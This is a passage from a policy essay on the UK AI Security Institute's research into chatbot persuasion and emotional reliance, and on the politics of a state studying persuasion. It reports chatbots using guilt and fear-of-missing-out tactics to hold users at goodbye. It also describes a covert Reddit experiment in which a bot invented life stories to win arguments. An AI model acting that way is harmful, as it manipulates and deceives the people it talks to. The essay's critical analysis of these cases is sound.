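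There is little sign that the most advanced capabilities make reliance worse. The institute's own trial produced attachment using an open model from 2024, and moderate warmth had the strongest effect. Product design may matter more. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* cites research in which 37% to 40% of chatbots' replies to a goodbye used guilt, fear of missing out or similar pressure, and these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A company could build such replies into a far weaker chatbot. Lifelike voices and video may strengthen the link between reliance and advanced AI, but researchers would have to show that these features increase reliance and not just enjoyment.

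The case for public research is much stronger. Companies hold most of the data and make money from users who keep coming back, so they have little reason to look for harm. Long trials are expensive, and the evidence has basic gaps. For example, the same review found no studies on whether friends or family can help someone break an unhealthy dependence on a chatbot.

Emotional reliance is therefore a reasonable subject for a government institute but not, on present evidence, a frontier security risk. It fits better under the criteria of the AI Security Institute's Societal Resilience team, which cover serious harms that the institute can feasibly track and reduce, whether or not they threaten national security.

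### Where the Trends Report puts persuasion

The institute has not been consistent about whether persuasion is a security matter. In the Trends Report, AISI names persuasion as one of "three domains critical to security and innovation", alongside cyber and chemistry and biology. It promises findings from each, but that section covers only the other two. The persuasion results appear three sections later, under societal impacts, next to emotional dependence. Someone may have moved them late in the editing without updating the introduction. The accompanying factsheet, the UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), again lists human influence with cyber security, biology and chemistry, and autonomous behaviour.

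AISI limits its societal section to impacts "closely coupled with capability progress", and it counts persuasion and emotional dependence among them. It leaves out "more diffuse" effects on the economy or the environment.

There is some reason to count persuasion as a frontier security risk, since larger open models were more persuasive when they all had the same further training. AISI writes that the same was true of commercial models, but the study's estimate for them was too uncertain to show it. The case for emotional dependence is weaker. AISI's evidence in that part of the report is a survey of how many people use AI for comfort and a study of forum posts during an outage. Neither compares more capable models with less capable ones, and emotional use could double just because chatbots became more popular.

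The boundary also fits poorly with the research agenda, in which the institute planned to model threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market. Such effects are too diffuse to trace to one model, but they could harm more people than a persuasive chatbot. The boundary is useful for deciding what model testers can measure, but it is a poor guide to which harms are the most serious.

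### The objection that these harms are a distraction

People who worry mainly about catastrophe can object that persuasion and emotional reliance are modest risks, that they are hard to trace and already the responsibility of regulators, and that money spent on them leaves less for work on weapons or loss of control.

*Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* supports part of this. It concludes that AI is unlikely at present to pose a serious threat through extreme persuasion of individuals, and that people who want to reduce AI risk have more effective things to work on. Many famous persuasion techniques are weak. For instance, asking for a small favour before a large one explains only 2% to 3% of the variation in whether people comply. The effects of political advertising are consistently tiny, and Cambridge Analytica's claims about its psychological targeting have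 not held up.

Much of this research concerns brief encounters between people or one-way advertisements. Conversations with AI have since changed opinions more than that research would suggest. The review also treats dependency as the greater danger and calls for more research on the long-term influence of AI companions. It therefore gives good reason to spend less on one-off persuasion, but not to drop the whole subject.

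AISI itself provides evidence for the modest view. It wrote in the Trends Report that growing persuasive ability had "not yet manifested in increased real-world belief in misinformation", though it noted that other studies had found otherwise. But its evidence came mostly from ordinary chatbots and has little bearing on chatbots set up to mislead.

The point about regulators is only partly right, because they mostly act after a product is on sale. The institute's research could help them decide what to investigate.

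The argument about resources is harder to answer. A psychologist who runs trials on companionship could not easily switch to studying viruses, but the money for the trial and the directors' attention could go elsewhere. The objection is also stronger if AI is advancing as fast as the directors told the prime minister in November 2026. In that case the institute should protect its work on deception, which supports its research on cyberattacks and control. Universities and research councils could take over much of the work on emotional reliance with less loss, if someone paid them to do it.

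### The objection that security is too narrow

Other critics want the institute to cover more. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), published nine months before the renaming, argued that AI safety should mean protecting people and society from the whole range of harms, from individual failures to structural ones.

They based this on interviews with dozens of people who work on testing AI. They found that current methods deal with some risks better than others and are particularly bad at detecting effects on minority groups. A test of one version of a model may also reveal little about a product later built on it. Above all, they argued that safety depends on where people use a system and how it changes their behaviour, so testing a model by itself will miss much of the danger. They wanted the institute to work with sector regulators and to have legal powers to obtain models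 and block their release.

The renaming sharpened these complaints. The Independent reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". A blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute argues that no safety-critical field has ever become safer by narrowing the knowledge it draws on.

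The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, replied that its focus "from the start has been on security", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. This is hard to reconcile with Rishi Sunak's promise as prime minister in 2023 that the institute would explore all the risks, including "social harms like bias and misinformation". Kyle gave a better reply, that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. A specialised institute can't do everything, and a biased benefits system often involves simple software rather than frontier AI.

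Research on influence also partly answers the Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism. A randomised trial with thousands of people measures how a system changes human behaviour, which testing the model alone does not. The trials still take place in artificial conditions, but they are closer to what the critics wanted than most of the AI Security Institute's automated tests.

However, bias and influence are hard to separate. In its early test of career advice, the institute found that a model recommended very different jobs to teenagers with richer and poorer parents. Its later trial found that many people follow a chatbot's advice about their careers. Together, these results raise the question of whether chatbots steer poorer teenagers towards less well-paid work. The institute has the skills to find out, but a minister has told it not to focus on bias. The critics are right to object to this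 limit, because it divides a subject the institute already studies. This does not mean the institute should take on every form of everyday harm.

### A state body that studies political persuasion

A government that studies how to change voters' minds has a stake in the result. Many of the policies in the institute's experiments are current political issues on which ministers have positions. In the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said that the institute's work did not focus on freedom of speech, but that the government had a responsibility to "defend our democratic way of life". It would be difficult to study political persuasion in order to defend democracy without touching on political speech.

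Suppose the institute privately told a developer that its chatbot was unusually good at persuading people to oppose a government policy. The developer might make the chatbot refuse to argue about that policy, to stay on good terms with the government. Users would lose access to a lawful argument without knowing why, even though no minister had banned it.

The institute can reduce this danger by measuring how strongly a model persuades without judging which opinion it persuades people to hold. A fair test would have each model argue for and against the same policies, and would hold both sides to the same standard. It would be even better if the institute published any advice it gives developers about models' answers to political questions.

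Questions of fact are more difficult. In the political information trial, researchers had to decide which statements about immigration, climate change and criminal justice were true, and some of those decisions are contentious. *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that even a careful effort to keep AI truthful could lock in existing biases and assumptions. Publishing the statements and the evidence for them lets outsiders object, and joint work with universities makes it harder for a minister to interfere.

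The Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed letting the AI Security Institute block unsafe models. That power makes sense for a system that helps people build weapons. If it also covered political persuasion, a government could stop the release of a chatbot because of its effect on public opinion. The AI Security Institute's lack of legal power protects against this. Parliament could give it stronger powers over other risks and leave out political persuasion.

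The findings could also help someone who wants to manipulate people. The most effective instruction in the persuasion study was to supply facts and evidence. A campaign manager could easily copy this, but could also have found it by trial and error, so withholding it would have achieved little, while publishing it told developers and voters what to watch for. There is a stronger case for withholding the model trained to pick the most persuasive replies and the thousands of conversations used to train it, because these would be expensive to reproduce. In the Trends Report, AISI withheld details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, and it could apply the same rule to persuasion.

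Research on who is easiest to deceive needs particular care. The deduction game was partly meant to test whether some groups of people are more susceptible to AI deception than others. The answer could help a bank protect its customers or a fraudster choose his victims. The AI Security Institute also shares findings with national security partners, some of whom may have their own reasons to influence people abroad. A public rule against using this research for government campaigns or covert influence would reduce some of the suspicion, though outsiders would find it hard to check whether the rule was followed.

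How researchers treat participants also matters. In an experiment that Willison described, a research team secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit debate forum, and the bot invented life stories to win arguments. The team defended the deception by citing the subject's importance, and the forum's moderators replied that researchers had already studied the risks of manipulation extensively. If a government secretly tried to change its own citizens' political opinions, even for research, it would be doing what the institute exists to warn against. Participants in the institute's persuasion research agreed to take part and learned afterwards that the AI had been trying to persuade them. This may make the research less realistic than a covert experiment, but the loss of realism is justified.
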